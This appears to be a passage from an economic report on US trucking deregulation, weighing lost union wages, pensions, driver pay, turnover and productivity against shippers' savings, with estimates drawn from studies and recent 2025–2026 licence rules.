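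The fall in union membership lowered the average driver's pay by about two-thirds as much as the fall in the union premium did. This calculation assumes a non-union wage of $10 an hour throughout and uses Rose's premiums of 49 percent before reform and 26.5 percent after. With 55.8 percent of for-hire drivers in the union, the average wage before reform is $12.73. The smaller premium lowers it by $1.25, to $11.48, and the fall in union membership to 24.9 percent lowers it by another $0.82, to $10.66. Rose's total of $950 million to $1.6 billion is based on the fall in the premium, so it probably leaves out much of the effect of lower union membership.

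Hirsch concluded that the Teamsters would have had to make significantly larger pay concessions to prevent the decline in membership, and a rough calculation shows why. If drivers' pay makes up 40 percent of a non-union carrier's costs, a 48 percent premium makes a union carrier's costs 19 percent higher. A 30 percent premium still makes them 12 percent higher, in a business where profit margins are often below 5 percent. Only a premium close to zero would have let a union truckload carrier match a non-union one on rates, and members might then have seen little reason to pay dues.

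The union did make concessions on work rules. According to Engel, its 1994 national contract let carriers send up to 28 percent of their freight partly by rail and use "sleeper teams", in which one driver sleeps while the other drives. Both changes helped union carriers compete, but the use of rail left their drivers with fewer miles to drive.

Displaced drivers got almost no compensation. GAO reports that Congress chose not to include labour protection in the 1980 Act, though a House committee promised to consider it if reform caused substantial hardship. Hendricks and Sassalos describe the Act as offering some protection, but say the government refused to attribute job losses to deregulation while total trucking employment was growing. Carriers, by contrast, received a tax deduction within about a year for their certificates, which had become worthless.

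Some drivers who had been shut out of better-paid jobs may have gained. Peoples writes in a later commentary that discriminatory hiring in high-wage long-distance trucking became less common under competition. The premiums union members lost include some that other drivers had little chance of earning.

### Pensions

Part of a Teamster's pay was a pension from a fund that many employers shared. Such a fund works well while new carriers replace those that leave, but after 1980 the new carriers were mostly non-union and did not join. When a carrier went bankrupt, the fund still owed pensions to its drivers but had one fewer employer contributing. The 1980 pension law charged departing carriers for their part of any shortfall, but bankrupt ones often couldn't pay. Transport Motor Express, for instance, owed at least $4.4 million more than it was worth, which left others to cover the difference.

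The largest of these funds to run into trouble, the Central States Pension Fund, expected by the early 2020s to run out of money in 2025. Retirees would then have depended on the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer of private pensions. According to PBGC, its lower guarantee would have cut their benefits by roughly 60 percent.

In December 2022 the Biden administration announced nearly $36 billion for the Central States pension fund, as Lieb (2022) reported for the Associated Press. The money came from the American Rescue Plan, the $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law of 2021. The fund received about $35.8 billion on 12 January 2023, according to Voices for Pension Security's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation Approves Central States’ Application for Special Financial Assistance*. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s Massive Pension Bailout Follows Years of Rescue Efforts*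 (2022) describes it as the largest taxpayer-funded award in a programme that the government expected to cost $90 billion and to help about 200 union-backed plans. The money should allow the fund to pay full benefits until at least 2051.

PLANSPONSOR's *Central States Teamsters Pension Fund Becomes the Largest SFA Rescue* gives the number of participants as 357,056, so the payment works out at about $100,000 each. If Rose's annual estimates are in mid-1980s dollars, the whole payment equals roughly eight to fourteen years of union drivers' lost pay, adjusted for inflation. It spared retired drivers most of a loss that would have been among the largest of all, and taxpayers bore that loss instead, more than forty years after shippers began to pay lower rates.

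Deregulation accounts for only part of that bill. The fund also covers workers in construction and food processing, and pension funds can fall short because of poor investments or overgenerous promises as well as the loss of contributing employers. Still, a fund built on unionised freight carriers would have been in much better shape if the carriers that replaced them had paid into it.

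## Non-union drivers and owner-operators: pay, hours and jobs

Most people who took up trucking after 1980 never had a union premium to lose. Hirsch's survey evidence suggests that reform changed little for non-union drivers, whose pay still tracked that of similar workers. Michael Belzer, a former trucker who became an economist, argues in *Paying the Toll*, for the Economic Policy Institute, that reform hurt non-union drivers directly. He writes that most non-union truckload drivers aren't paid for loading and unloading, or for the hours or even days they spend waiting for a dock, a new load or a repair.

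Surveys can easily miss a fall in hourly pay. Hirsch divided each driver's usual weekly earnings by weekly hours. A driver who leaves out time spent waiting at a dock will seem to earn more per hour than they do, and if waiting grew after 1980, the survey missed a fall in pay. Annual earnings don't account for hours at all. A driver who earns $50,000 for 2,500 hours of work, and some years later the same $50,000 for 3,000 hours, has lost a sixth of their hourly pay.

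Belzer calculates that the average annual wages of non-supervisory trucking employees still fell by nearly $6,700, or 26.8 percent, between 1978 and 1990 (in 1982–84 dollars), while those of similar employees in manufacturing and services fell by $1,900. But the trucking average reflects both Teamsters losing their union wage premium and union jobs disappearing, so it cannot show what happened to drivers who were non-union all along.

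There is little evidence on hours. Engel cites research showing that paid hours fell between 1973 and 1985, and fell more for non-union drivers than for union ones. Drivers may have worked less, or, as Belzer argues, more of their work may have become unpaid. Belzer also reports that the gap between union and non-union wages nearly doubled in the first decade, but household surveys, which cover drivers as a whole, suggest the opposite.

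### Pay by the mile

Most long-distance truckload carriers pay by the mile. They use a standard mileage for each trip, not the odometer reading (Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues, 2023, *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*). Suppose a carrier pays 50 cents a mile and the truck averages 50 miles an hour. The driver then makes $25 for each hour of driving. In a 60-hour week with 45 hours of driving and 15 of loading, waiting and paperwork, the driver earns $1,125, or $18.75 for each hour of work. If slow warehouses turn five of the driving hours into waiting, the week's pay falls to $1,000, or $16.67 an hour.

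The warehouse loses nothing by the delay unless its contract makes it pay. Belzer argues that carriers also have little reason to fix such delays, because they don't pay for the driver's waiting time. That slightly overstates the case, since a truck standing at a dock earns no revenue. Economists typically reply that drivers care about their weekly pay and hours, so a carrier with long waits has to offer a higher mileage rate to keep its drivers. This is probably true for experienced drivers. But people new to the industry know much less than the carrier about how long they will wait, and truckload carriers hire a lot of new people.

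Federal law does little to raise drivers' hourly pay. Most American employees get time and a half after 40 hours a week, but the law exempts workers whose hours the Department of Transportation regulates. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), the exemption covers most employees whose main job is moving goods in interstate commerce, even those who never cross a state line. The minimum wage still applies, but at $7.25 an hour it comes to only $435 for the 60-hour week in the example.

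If the overtime rule applied, the usual federal method for piecework would add half the average hourly rate for each hour beyond 40. The driver earning $1,125 would get another $187.50, a raise of one-sixth. Carriers might take some of that back by cutting the mileage rate. The overtime exemption is older than deregulation, so it cannot by itself explain a fall in pay after 1980. But union contracts had often guaranteed pay for delays, and as those contracts disappeared, more drivers had to rely on federal law, which did not guarantee that pay.

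Safety rules limit drivers to roughly 60 hours of work in seven days or 70 in eight. Until 2004, a driver could stretch the working day by logging waiting time as off duty. Since then, drivers have had to stop driving 14 hours after their day begins, whatever they did in between, and since 2017 most trucks have carried electronic logs that make cheating harder. A driver who spends six hours at a dock now has at most eight hours left to earn anything.

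### Jobs lost and jobs gained

Trucking payrolls fell by 183,000 jobs, or 13 percent, between June 1979 and February 1983, according to Engel, and took about two years to recover. The industry lost 104,000 jobs by September 1980 and another 91,000 from January 1981, around the two recessions of those years. Trucking employment normally falls when factories cut production. In the 1973–75 recession, before any reform, the industry lost 108,000 jobs, or 9 percent, compared with 8 and 7 percent in the two later slumps.

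By that comparison, the recessions could account for nearly all of the loss. They don't explain why the industry regained only 12,000 jobs between them, and Engel suspects that carriers were restructuring in response to the new law. The loss is also measured from a peak in June 1979 that may include jobs created by early reform, since the ICC had begun admitting more carriers in 1978 and employment grew faster just before the Act than after it. Reform added jobs because lower rates brought in more freight, but it also cut them because fuller trucks and shorter routes reduced the number of drivers needed to move that freight. Engel speculates that the losses were "a bit of both" recession and reform, and the payroll data don't allow a more exact answer.

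Payroll jobs in trucking and warehousing rose from 1.2 million in 1983 to almost 1.9 million in 1996. Some of that growth came from reclassifying existing jobs. When a grocery chain closed its own fleet and hired a carrier, for example, its drivers' jobs moved from the retail statistics to the trucking statistics.

### Who got in

The 1980 Act let owner-operators, who had campaigned for reform, apply for their own licences. It also expanded the list of exempt goods and banned forcing truckers to hire loading help without compensation. Using the Current Population Survey, Peoples and Peteraf (1995) found in *Deregulation and the Competitive Fringe* that owner-operators rose from 22 percent of drivers in for-hire trucking in 1973–78 to 47 percent in 1979–88.

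To see how much of this was due to deregulation, they estimated a probit model, which relates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. The factors included the driver's age, schooling, race and region, along with fuel prices, unemployment, union strength and the gap between company drivers' and owner-operators' earnings. With these held at their later averages, the probability that a driver was an owner-operator rose from 21 to 47 percent once reform began. That estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed after 1978 and was not among the factors.

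The direction is believable, but the size is not. Engel counts 238,000 self-employed truckers in 1983, against 1.13 million people on the payrolls of trucking and courier firms. The self-employed could have been 47 percent of drivers only if fewer than a quarter of the people on those payrolls were drivers. Drivers are more than half of the for-hire workforce today. If the proportion was the same in 1983, owner-operators would have been closer to 27 percent of drivers.

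The number of owner-operators grew, but their average real earnings fell from $23,671 a year to $22,615, in 1985 dollars. Company drivers' earnings fell further, from $27,222 to $24,834, but remained higher. Peoples and Peteraf infer that reform made self-employment more attractive relative to a company job, because drivers chose it more often. But drivers could choose it without being better off than before, for example by buying a truck after a union employer went bankrupt. Peoples and Peteraf also find that drivers are more likely to work for themselves when unemployment is high.

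Some carriers have also used ownership to move risk onto drivers. American Compass' *How deregulation of trucking has failed truckers*, written by a working trucker, describes "lease-operator" schemes in which a carrier picks out a driver after a few months and offers a path to owning a truck. The driver takes on the bills, and the truck costs around $200,000 and loses value quickly. Some drivers have succeeded, but many have failed, and some have sued carriers and won.

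Before reform, according to Peoples, carriers kept Black drivers largely in lower-paid local work, and most of those who did drive long-haul worked for smaller, less profitable firms. Carriers with protected profits could afford to turn away good Black applicants, and competition made that more expensive. In Peoples and Peteraf's data, the Black share of company drivers rose from 7.3 to 9.4 percent after reform, while the Black share of owner-operators fell from 9.8 to 7.0 percent. Across both groups, the share rose only from 7.8 to 8.2 percent, so the change was mostly in which jobs Black drivers held. The figures do not separate long-haul from local work, so they don't show whether more Black drivers got long-haul jobs. The company jobs they moved into paid less than they had in the 1970s.

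### Why truckload drivers keep quitting

Burks and colleagues calculate from trade-association surveys that, from 1996 to early 2023, annual driver turnover averaged 92.7 percent at large truckload carriers, 11.8 percent among long-distance drivers at LTL carriers, and 15 percent in private fleets. Most drivers can stay all year even when turnover is 93 percent. For example, a carrier with 100 drivers has that rate if 69 of them stay and each of the other 31 jobs changes hands three times. Turnover at large truckload carriers was 39 percent even in early 2010, when other blue-collar jobs were very scarce. *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe 2026) gives more recent rates of 44.2 percent at for-hire fleets and 17.1 percent at private ones, but the first figure covers all for-hire fleets, so it is not comparable with the figures for large truckload carriers.

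The American Trucking Associations has long said that the industry is short of drivers. In 2005 its consultants forecast a shortfall of 111,000 by 2014 unless the market adjusted, which it did as carriers raised pay and drew in new drivers. Burks and Monaco (2018), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, compared truckers with other blue-collar workers between 2003 and 2017. They found a somewhat tight labour market that otherwise behaved normally, with people entering when driving paid better than the alternatives and leaving when it paid worse. A persistent shortage would be odd, because a commercial licence takes only six or seven weeks of full-time training. Burks and Monaco argue that the shortage managers experience is mostly turnover in long-distance truckload, which employs about a fifth of heavy-truck drivers.

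A carrier could reduce turnover by paying more, but the raises often cost more than they save. For example, a carrier with 100 drivers, 90 percent turnover and a cost of $8,000 to replace each driver who leaves would spend $1 million a year to give everyone a $10,000 raise. If the raise cut turnover in half, the carrier would save $360,000 a year.

Burks and colleagues turn this into a formal model. Each driver has an ideal number of loads per month, which is higher when each load pays more. Too few loads mean too little money, and too many mean too little time at home. Quits rise with the square of the gap between the ideal number and the actual one. The carrier chooses the pay per load and how hard to work each truck, so as to minimise the combined cost of trucks, wages and training. With one driver per truck, the cheapest quit rate is:

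quit rate = K ÷ [T × (2sT − 1)]

Here K is the cost of a truck, T is the cost of training a replacement and s is how strongly drivers react to a workload they dislike. The gap is never zero unless trucks are free or training is infinitely expensive, because quits rise with the square of the gap. When the gap is tiny, widening it slightly causes almost no extra quits but lets the carrier pay a little less on every load, so the carrier always sets a workload somewhat past the one that suits the driver. Cheaper training widens the gap. If that is right, the public grants that help pay for truck-driving schools, which American Compass puts at hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades, have encouraged the driver turnover they were meant to reduce.

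In 1997 J.B. Hunt raised starting pay by 35 percent, closed its school for beginners and hired only experienced drivers. Turnover and crash rates both halved. In 2002 it cut starting pay back to near the old level, and Burks and colleagues conclude that the high-pay policy was no cheaper than the old one. This was one firm, and it changed course just after a recession, when drivers were probably easier to find. But carriers compete mainly on price, so a policy that only breaks even is hard to keep up.

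### Did drivers' pay collapse or rise?

American Compass quotes the sociologist Steve Viscelli, who writes that long-haul truckers produce twice as much as they did in the late 1970s for wages 40 percent lower. Others can cite federal data showing that drivers' pay has risen for years and conclude that truckers are better off.

| Measure, after inflation | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
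| Compensation per mile | 1977 to 1987 | −44% | Corsi and Stowers |
| Hourly pay, trucking employees | 1978 to 1996 | −40% | Engel |
| Annual wages, non-supervisory employees | 1978 to 1990 | −27% | Economic Policy Institute |
| Annual earnings, company drivers | 1973–78 to 1979–88 | −9% | Peoples and Peteraf |
| Hourly pay, non-union drivers | 1973–78 to 1979–85 | almost none | Hirsch |
| Hourly pay, long-distance general freight | 2009 to 2016 | +11% | Burks and colleagues |

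The results depend heavily on the start year. The biggest declines are measured from 1977 or 1978, when Teamsters contracts were still at full strength. The rise is measured from 2009, in the aftermath of a deep recession, so it leaves out deregulation entirely.

Pay per mile can also fall while hourly pay stays the same. Suppose a driver earns $200 for a ten-hour day and covers 400 miles. If longer hauls with fewer stops let the driver cover 550 miles in the same day for the same $200, pay per mile falls 27 percent, from 50 cents to 36, but hourly pay does not change. The average truckload haul lengthened by about 100 miles between 1977 and 1987, so the drop in pay per mile overstates the drop in hourly pay. But longer hauls usually mean more nights away from home, which wage figures don't measure.

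Engel and Hirsch also adjust for inflation differently. Engel uses a consumer price index for wage earners that counted house prices and mortgage interest until 1985, and so showed very high inflation around 1980. Hirsch uses the price measure from the national accounts, which did not count them. The choice of index doesn't affect how truckers' pay changed relative to other workers' pay. By Engel's index, hourly pay fell 40 percent in trucking and 13 percent in the private sector as a whole, so truckers' pay fell 31 percent relative to the private sector (0.60/0.87 = 0.69).

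Union losses could account for about half of that relative decline. By Rose's figures, the smaller union premium and lower union membership together would have cut the average for-hire driver's wage by 16 percent even if non-union pay had not changed. The rest of the decline suggests that non-union drivers, who had kept pace with similar workers until 1985, fell behind them over the next decade, though this is uncertain because Engel's series also covers dockworkers, clerks and couriers.

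Average pay can also fall without anyone taking a cut. If 100 drivers earning $15 an hour are joined by 100 former warehouse workers whose pay rises from $8 to $10, the average drops from $15 to $12.50, though the newcomers are better off. Some of this surely happened, given how many people entered the industry, and it is the best argument for the optimistic reading. Cheaper goods are a weaker argument. If shippers had passed on all the gains that Morrison and Winston estimated, a family of four would have saved about $270 a year, while the average company driver's earnings fell by almost $2,400.

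### Fewer drivers and higher pay in 2025 and 2026

Pay has recently risen because the government reduced the supply of drivers. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation ordered stricter enforcement of its English-language requirement, which took almost 10,000 drivers off the road by the end of the year, according to Phenomenal World. In March 2026 the federal trucking regulator rewrote its rules on commercial licences for foreign nationals, and an estimated 97 percent of the 200,000 holders will no longer qualify. J.B. Hunt expects the two measures to remove between 214,000 and 437,000 licence holders over two or three years. Phenomenal World gives this as 5.6 to 11.4 percent of heavy-truck drivers, but those percentages imply 3.8 million drivers, and the country has only about 2.07 million. Many licence holders do other work, so the effect on trucking depends on how many of those removed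 were working as drivers.

Carriers soon had more freight than they wanted at the going price. In February 2026 they turned down 14.3 percent of the loads shippers offered them, compared with an average below 5 percent from 2023 to 2025. Phenomenal World also credited demand from data-centre construction, but in October *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026) still described freight demand as sluggish and attributed the improvement to lost capacity.

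Drivers' pay had already risen in 2025, according to American Trucking Associations figures in *Driver pay continues to rise as trucking emerges from a tough four years* (Guthrie, 2026). By September 2026 two carriers, Nussbaum and Roehl, had announced their second raise of the year, amid a run of large increases elsewhere (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Nussbaum, Roehl Announce Second Driver Pay Increase This Year*, 2026). In November Shaver (2026) reported in *Driver pay changes hit a four-year high* that wage growth was uneven, and warned fleets that higher mileage rates alone might not attract experienced drivers. In the earlier example, a raise from 50 to 55 cents a mile is worth $112.50 over 2,250 miles, but about four more hours at the dock instead of driving would cancel it.

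*Keep ’em rolling* (Abbott, 2026) reported in October that shippers are paying higher rates. These raises come from that money, not from any saving in the cost of moving freight. Drivers who have kept their licences are getting part of it, but others have lost their licences and their jobs.

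## How much was a real saving and how much a transfer

We can estimate how much of the fall in freight rates was only a transfer by comparing what shippers gained with what drivers and carriers' owners lost. Two figures from Rose allow a rough first estimate. Non-union trucking wages were 25 to 35 percent below union wages, and labour made up 60 percent of operating costs.

### What cheaper labour can explain

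If labour makes up 60 percent of a union carrier's costs and non-union wages are 25 to 35 percent lower, a new carrier paying non-union wages could undercut it by 15 to 21 percent without running its trucks any better. Deregulation lowered rates by about 15 to 25 percent by the mid-1980s, so cheaper labour could account for nearly all of the fall. In that case, nearly all of the fall would be a transfer from Teamsters to shippers.

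The match does not prove this, because the arithmetic assumes every driver belonged to a union before reform and none did afterwards. Only about 56 percent of for-hire drivers belonged to a union just before reform, and the smaller union wage premium and lower membership together cut the average for-hire wage by about 16 percent. If other employees' pay fell in proportion, that would cut costs by about 10 percent, which is between two-fifths and two-thirds of the fall in rates. Even this estimate is probably too high for the mid-1980s, because it uses union membership in 1995.

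Lower union wages explain the fall in rates least well in truckload freight. In 1978, only about a quarter of drivers at mainly truckload carriers were union members. If all of them had lost a 50 percent wage premium, average pay would have fallen 12 percent and costs 7 percent. That 7 percent is well short of the 25 percent drop in truckload rates that Moore's shippers reported, but more than the lowest estimate of 3 percent.

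Part of the union premium also paid for better drivers. Belzer's Economic Policy Institute report cites a guess by Hirsch that this part was about half. A carrier that replaces a careful driver on $13 an hour with a beginner on $10 saves $3 an hour, but it may lose some of that to crashes and damaged freight, and part of the shipper's lower rate would then reflect worse service.

Some of the cut in labour costs may also have been a real saving. Piper (1993), in *Trucking Productivity as Viewed from the Loading Dock*, reports that most Teamster agreements shed slack and padded overtime during the 1980s. This was a real saving if drivers had been spending nine hours on an eight-hour job, because it freed an hour for other work, but a transfer if they had been working eight hours and collecting pay for nine.

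### Empty trips, detours and private fleets

The old rules made trucks drive unnecessary miles, so deregulation could produce a real saving. When Carter signed the 1980 Act, he predicted that it would save hundreds of millions of gallons of fuel a year, in a statement quoted by the Regulatory Studies Center (2020) at George Washington University. If that meant 300 million gallons, and trucks got five miles to the gallon, they would have driven 1.5 billion fewer miles a year. Shippers paid roughly $1.55 a mile in 1980, so those miles would have cost about $2.3 billion. This estimate rests on a politician's forecast and an assumed number of gallons, but it shows that cutting miles alone could have produced a real saving of billions of dollars a year.

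*U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation* (Winston 1998) reports that both truckload and LTL carriers substantially cut their empty miles. But a carrier can cut its own empty miles without cutting the industry's. Suppose shippers in one region send ten truckloads a week to another region, which sends six back. If different carriers hold the rights in each direction, ten trucks come home empty one way and six the other. If any truck can take any load, only four come home empty, so the industry makes 12 fewer empty trips. Once that has happened, a carrier that wins a return load from a competitor only shifts the empty trip to the competitor's truck. Piper makes this point, and adds that regions which receive more freight than they ship will always send some trucks away empty.

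Part of the 25 percent that shippers saved by hiring a carrier instead of running their own fleet was a real saving, because a carrier with many customers can fill a truck in both directions more easily than a grocery chain can. But Winston also attributes the higher cost of private fleets to their reliance on unionised drivers. To the extent that this is right, the saving was a transfer from fleet drivers to shippers. Union labour cannot be the main reason private fleets cost more, though, since only about a third of their drivers belonged to a union even before reform.

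Piper also lists savings that carriers would have made under any rules. Federal law allowed longer and heavier trucks on the interstates in 1983, and the oil shocks had already pushed manufacturers towards better engines, radial tyres and more streamlined cabs. Computers made it easier to plan routes. Regulated carriers would have adopted some of these improvements, though Winston argues they would have had less reason to redesign their networks around them.

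### What the cost studies found

Economists can separate savings due to lower wages from savings due to better operations by estimating a cost function, an equation that predicts a carrier's total cost from the amount of freight it moves, the prices it pays for labour, fuel and equipment, and features of its traffic such as the length of haul. Because the equation holds wages fixed, a carrier that only pays its drivers less does not look more efficient.

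Ying (1990), in *The Inefficiency of Regulating a Competitive Industry*, used this kind of model to simulate costs after reform. Costs rose slightly in 1980 because carriers spent money adjusting. The direct saving was 1 percent in 1981 and grew to 23 percent by 1984. Reform also changed the conditions included in the model, and these changes at first reduced costs and later raised them. Combining both effects, Ying found a cost increase of less than 1 percent in 1980 and a productivity gain of 16 percent by 1984.

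If most of that 16 percent was saved at given wages, it was a large real saving. Combined with the 10 percent from cheaper labour, it brings the total fall in costs to about 24 percent (0.84 × 0.90 = 0.76). That is at the top of the range for the fall in rates, and about three-fifths of it would be a real saving. The timing also makes sense, because a carrier can cut a wage offer in a week but needs years to rearrange its terminals.

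McMullen and Lee (1993), in *Assessing the Impact of Regulatory Reform on Motor Carrier Cost Efficiency*, followed 117 LTL carriers that were in business in both 1977 and 1988. They estimated a cost function for each year, then put 1988 prices and traffic into the 1977 equation to see how much each change affected costs.

| Average for the 117 carriers, 1988 dollars | 1977 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per employee | $41,210 | $35,790 |
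| Cost of hired trucks, per mile | $2.32 | $1.18 |
| Length of haul, miles | 221 | 303 |
| Average load, tons | 10.1 | 9.0 |

By 1988, changes in the prices carriers paid had lowered costs for carriers of every size, even though fuel had become more expensive. Pay had fallen 13 percent and the cost of hired trucks had halved. Many of the people who hire out trucks are owner-operators, so some of that saving came out of their incomes. Changes in traffic lowered costs for larger carriers and raised them for the smallest. McMullen and Lee attribute much of the fall in costs to the changes in prices and traffic, which makes the transfer look bigger than in Ying's results.

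They also found that the way carriers turned labour and trucks into deliveries had itself become cheaper. This is a real saving, but it combines the effect of the law with eleven years of ordinary technical progress. Their sample also leaves out every carrier that failed, so it does not represent the whole industry.

### Longer hauls and the illusion of productivity

Freight productivity usually means ton-miles per truck or per worker. *Stuck in the Slow Lane* (Boyer and Burks, 2007) argues that this measure made trucking look far more dynamic than it was. A long-haul truck spends most of its day at highway speed, while a short-haul truck spends much of its day loading, so the long-haul truck produces more ton-miles even if both drivers are equally efficient.

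If a short-haul truck produces 500,000 ton-miles a year and a long-haul truck 1.5 million, a fleet split evenly between them averages 1 million per truck. If the long-haul share rises to three-quarters, the average rises 25 percent to 1.25 million, even though each kind of truck produces the same amount as before.

The same thing had happened on the railroads. Ton-miles per worker-hour soared in the 1940s and 1950s, and a government task force concluded in 1973 that most of the gain came from losing short, awkward shipments to trucks. Boyer and Burks think trucking repeated the pattern. Trucking rates dropped because deregulation squeezed out rents, drivers' wages fell, and fuel became cheaper. The extra demand was mostly for long hauls, because trucks already served short routes intensively. On this view, lower costs raised measured productivity rather than the reverse, and much of the apparent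 efficiency was a by-product of the transfer.

To test this, they used a Census Bureau survey of trucks from 1982 to 1997 and looked only at the most common heavy rig, a tractor pulling an enclosed van. After adjusting for the kind of traffic each truck carried, they found that productivity had grown more slowly than in the economy as a whole. Higher speed limits and longer trailers explained most of the growth. They acknowledge that service became faster and more reliable, which ton-miles do not measure.

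This is the best argument against large real savings, but it has two gaps. The data begin in 1982, when carriers had already had four years to use their new freedom. The measure also misses the savings from ending detours. When Consolidated Freightways took its roundabout route from Minneapolis to Dallas, every extra mile with a load on board counted as output. Once the truck could go direct, it could deliver more freight in a year over the same number of miles, but its ton-miles would not change.

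Other evidence on physical productivity is no clearer. Rose found that intercity ton-miles per trucking employee stayed roughly constant after reform. McMullen and Lee cite a 1990 study that found carriers using more fuel per ton-mile. They attribute this to the loss of heavy freight to the railroads and to more frequent service, which meant trucks left less full. Official figures initially showed labour productivity falling after 1980. In 1989 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised them to show a rise of 48 to 57 percent over the same years, mainly because it had lowered its count of employees. It then stopped issuing new estimates because fewer and fewer carriers were filing usable reports.

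Cost per mile is also an imperfect measure of the saving. Winston reports that real operating costs per vehicle-mile had fallen 35 percent in LTL and at least 75 percent in truckload by the late 1990s. A truck still needs a driver, fuel and tyres, so greater efficiency alone could not plausibly have cut costs by 75 percent. Some of the fall probably reflects a change in freight, since Winston notes that truckload carriers had largely stopped hauling small shipments, which cost more to handle.

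### The Brookings study

*The Economic Effects of Surface Freight Deregulation* (Winston, Corsi and colleagues, 1990), a Brookings Institution book, is the most cited attempt to measure all the gains and losses together. It compares the rates, delivery times and profits that followed reform with estimates of what they would have been if regulation had continued. This avoids crediting deregulation with changes that recession or fuel prices caused, but the results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

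The book's estimates for 1985 are that trucking rates fell 17 percent for less-than-truckload freight and 3 percent for truckload. According to the Regulatory Studies Center's summary, the lower rates saved shippers about $6.8 billion a year in 1977 dollars, and faster trucking service was worth almost $1 billion more. On the railroads, delivery times fell by almost 30 percent, which was worth $2 billion to $6 billion.

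Brookings' description of the book gives a total gain of roughly $20 billion a year for shippers and their customers. Most of the difference between that figure and $6.8 billion comes from inflation and the railroads. The three gains add up to between $9.8 billion and $13.8 billion in 1977 dollars. Consumer prices nearly doubled between 1977 and 1988, so the sum is $19 billion to $27 billion in 1988 dollars, leaving aside any change in rail rates. The $20 billion is presumably in 1988 dollars too, because Daniel and Kleit report the book's net benefit of more than $16 billion a year in 1988 dollars. Trucking would then account for about $15 billion of the gross gain.

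Winston and colleagues also found that workers in both industries lost wages and jobs. In the 1998 article, Winston wrote that labour's losses across the deregulated industries were "at most a modest fraction" of consumers' gains.

Belzer used the same book to argue almost the reverse, that 83 percent of the gain was a transfer from trucking employees. The Economic Policy Institute report takes from it a lower figure for shippers' gains from trucking, an average of $4.78 billion a year in 1977 dollars. Lower rates accounted for 83 percent of that gain and faster service for 17 percent, and Belzer treats the entire gain from lower rates as money taken from workers. As support, the report compares the $94.4 billion in 1982–84 dollars that shippers gained from 1978 to 1990 with the $77.3 billion that employees lost over the same years, which is 82 percent as much.

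That agreement is mostly a coincidence. The first 83 percent shows only that shippers gained more from lower rates than from faster delivery, not what lowered the rates. The $77.3 billion counts the whole fall in trucking pay since 1978, although manufacturing workers' real pay was falling too. Subtracting the decline in manufacturing pay, using Belzer's yearly figures, leaves about $56 billion, or 60 percent of shippers' gains. If shippers gained $7.8 billion a year instead of $4.78 billion, the share is 37 percent.

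Even these percentages overstate workers' losses by counting a loss for people who took trucking jobs after 1978 and had never earned the old wage. But they also leave out any increase in unpaid waiting, which Belzer considers one of the main harms of reform. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of the total saving from trucking reform range from under $2 billion to as much as $80 billion a year, though most of the serious ones differ less than they appear to.

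The highest estimate comes from the Cato Institute, which campaigned for full deregulation. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast in 1980 that the Act would save consumers $5 billion to $8 billion a year by 1984, and Cato claimed that the benefits were ten times larger, or $50 billion to $80 billion. ICC-regulated carriers took in about $74 billion a year around 1990, so no fall in freight rates could produce such a sum. Another Cato article uses the Department of Transportation's range of $38 billion to $56 billion, which includes inventory savings.

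*Comments on "The U.S. Motor Carrier Industry Long After Deregulation"* (Roberts, 1992) is at the other end of the range, with a saving of about $1.6 billion a year. Roberts, a transport consultant, got this figure by treating the Department of Transportation's $10 billion estimate as a single sum and spreading it over 20 years at 8 percent interest. That calculation should give about $1 billion a year. More importantly, Allen and colleagues estimated a saving of $10 billion to $11 billion in each year, not in total.

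Roberts also rejected the Brookings total. He calculated that it required savings of $10 billion a year, nearly 14 percent of carriers' revenue, which he called "completely unbelievable". If savings that large had been possible, he argued, efficient carriers before reform would have had costs of only 86.5 cents for every dollar of revenue, and none did. Even J.B. Hunt, the most successful of the new truckload carriers, kept its costs that low for only a few years.

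The objection assumes that excess revenue would have shown up as profit. In the $100 haul example, only $5 of the unnecessary $30 was recorded as profit, and the other $25 was recorded as cost. Roberts himself thought the gains had come largely at the expense of organised labour, which is a reason not to look for them in profits.

His revenue figure suggests that the $6.8 billion may be too high. In 1977 dollars, $74 billion is about $34 billion, so the saving would be 20 percent of revenue. That is more than the 17 percent fall in LTL rates, and truckload rates supposedly fell only 3 percent. The lower figure that Belzer took from the book implies a saving on rates of about $4 billion, or 12 percent of revenue, which fits better. Shippers who used other kinds of truck may also have gained, which would explain part of the difference.

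Inflation explains much of the remaining difference between the estimates. In 1988 dollars, Morrison and Winston's later estimate of $18 billion a year is about $13.6 billion, and the Budget Office's forecast is $7 billion to $11.5 billion. The Department of Transportation's range falls between them. So the 1980 forecast was about right or somewhat low.

### Gains and losses by group

The table compares the more credible estimates, two of which are rough calculations. The loss from fewer union jobs is set at two-thirds of the loss from the smaller union premium, because it lowered the average driver's wage by two-thirds as much. The owner-operators' loss is the fall of about $1,050 in average yearly earnings multiplied by the 238,000 self-employed truckers of 1983. The range for the union premium comes from Rose's 1988 restatement of the earlier estimate.

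| Party | Gain or loss a year | Year's dollars | In 1988 dollars | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shippers and their customers: lower rates | +$4.0bn to +$6.8bn | 1977 | +$7.8bn to +$13.3bn | Medium |
| Shippers and their customers: faster service | +$0.8bn to +$1.0bn | 1977 | +$1.6bn to +$2.0bn | Fairly low |
| Shippers: smaller stocks | A gain, size unknown | – | – | Very low |
| Union drivers: smaller premium | −$1.0bn to −$1.8bn | 1986 | −$1.1bn to −$1.9bn | Medium |
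| Union drivers: fewer union jobs | −$0.7bn to −$1.3bn | 1988 | −$0.7bn to −$1.3bn | Low |
| Owner-operators: lower earnings | −$0.25bn | 1985 | −$0.3bn | Low |
| Non-union company drivers | Unclear | – | – | Low |
| Carriers' owners: lost excess profit | −$0.5bn | Mid-1980s | −$0.6bn | Medium |

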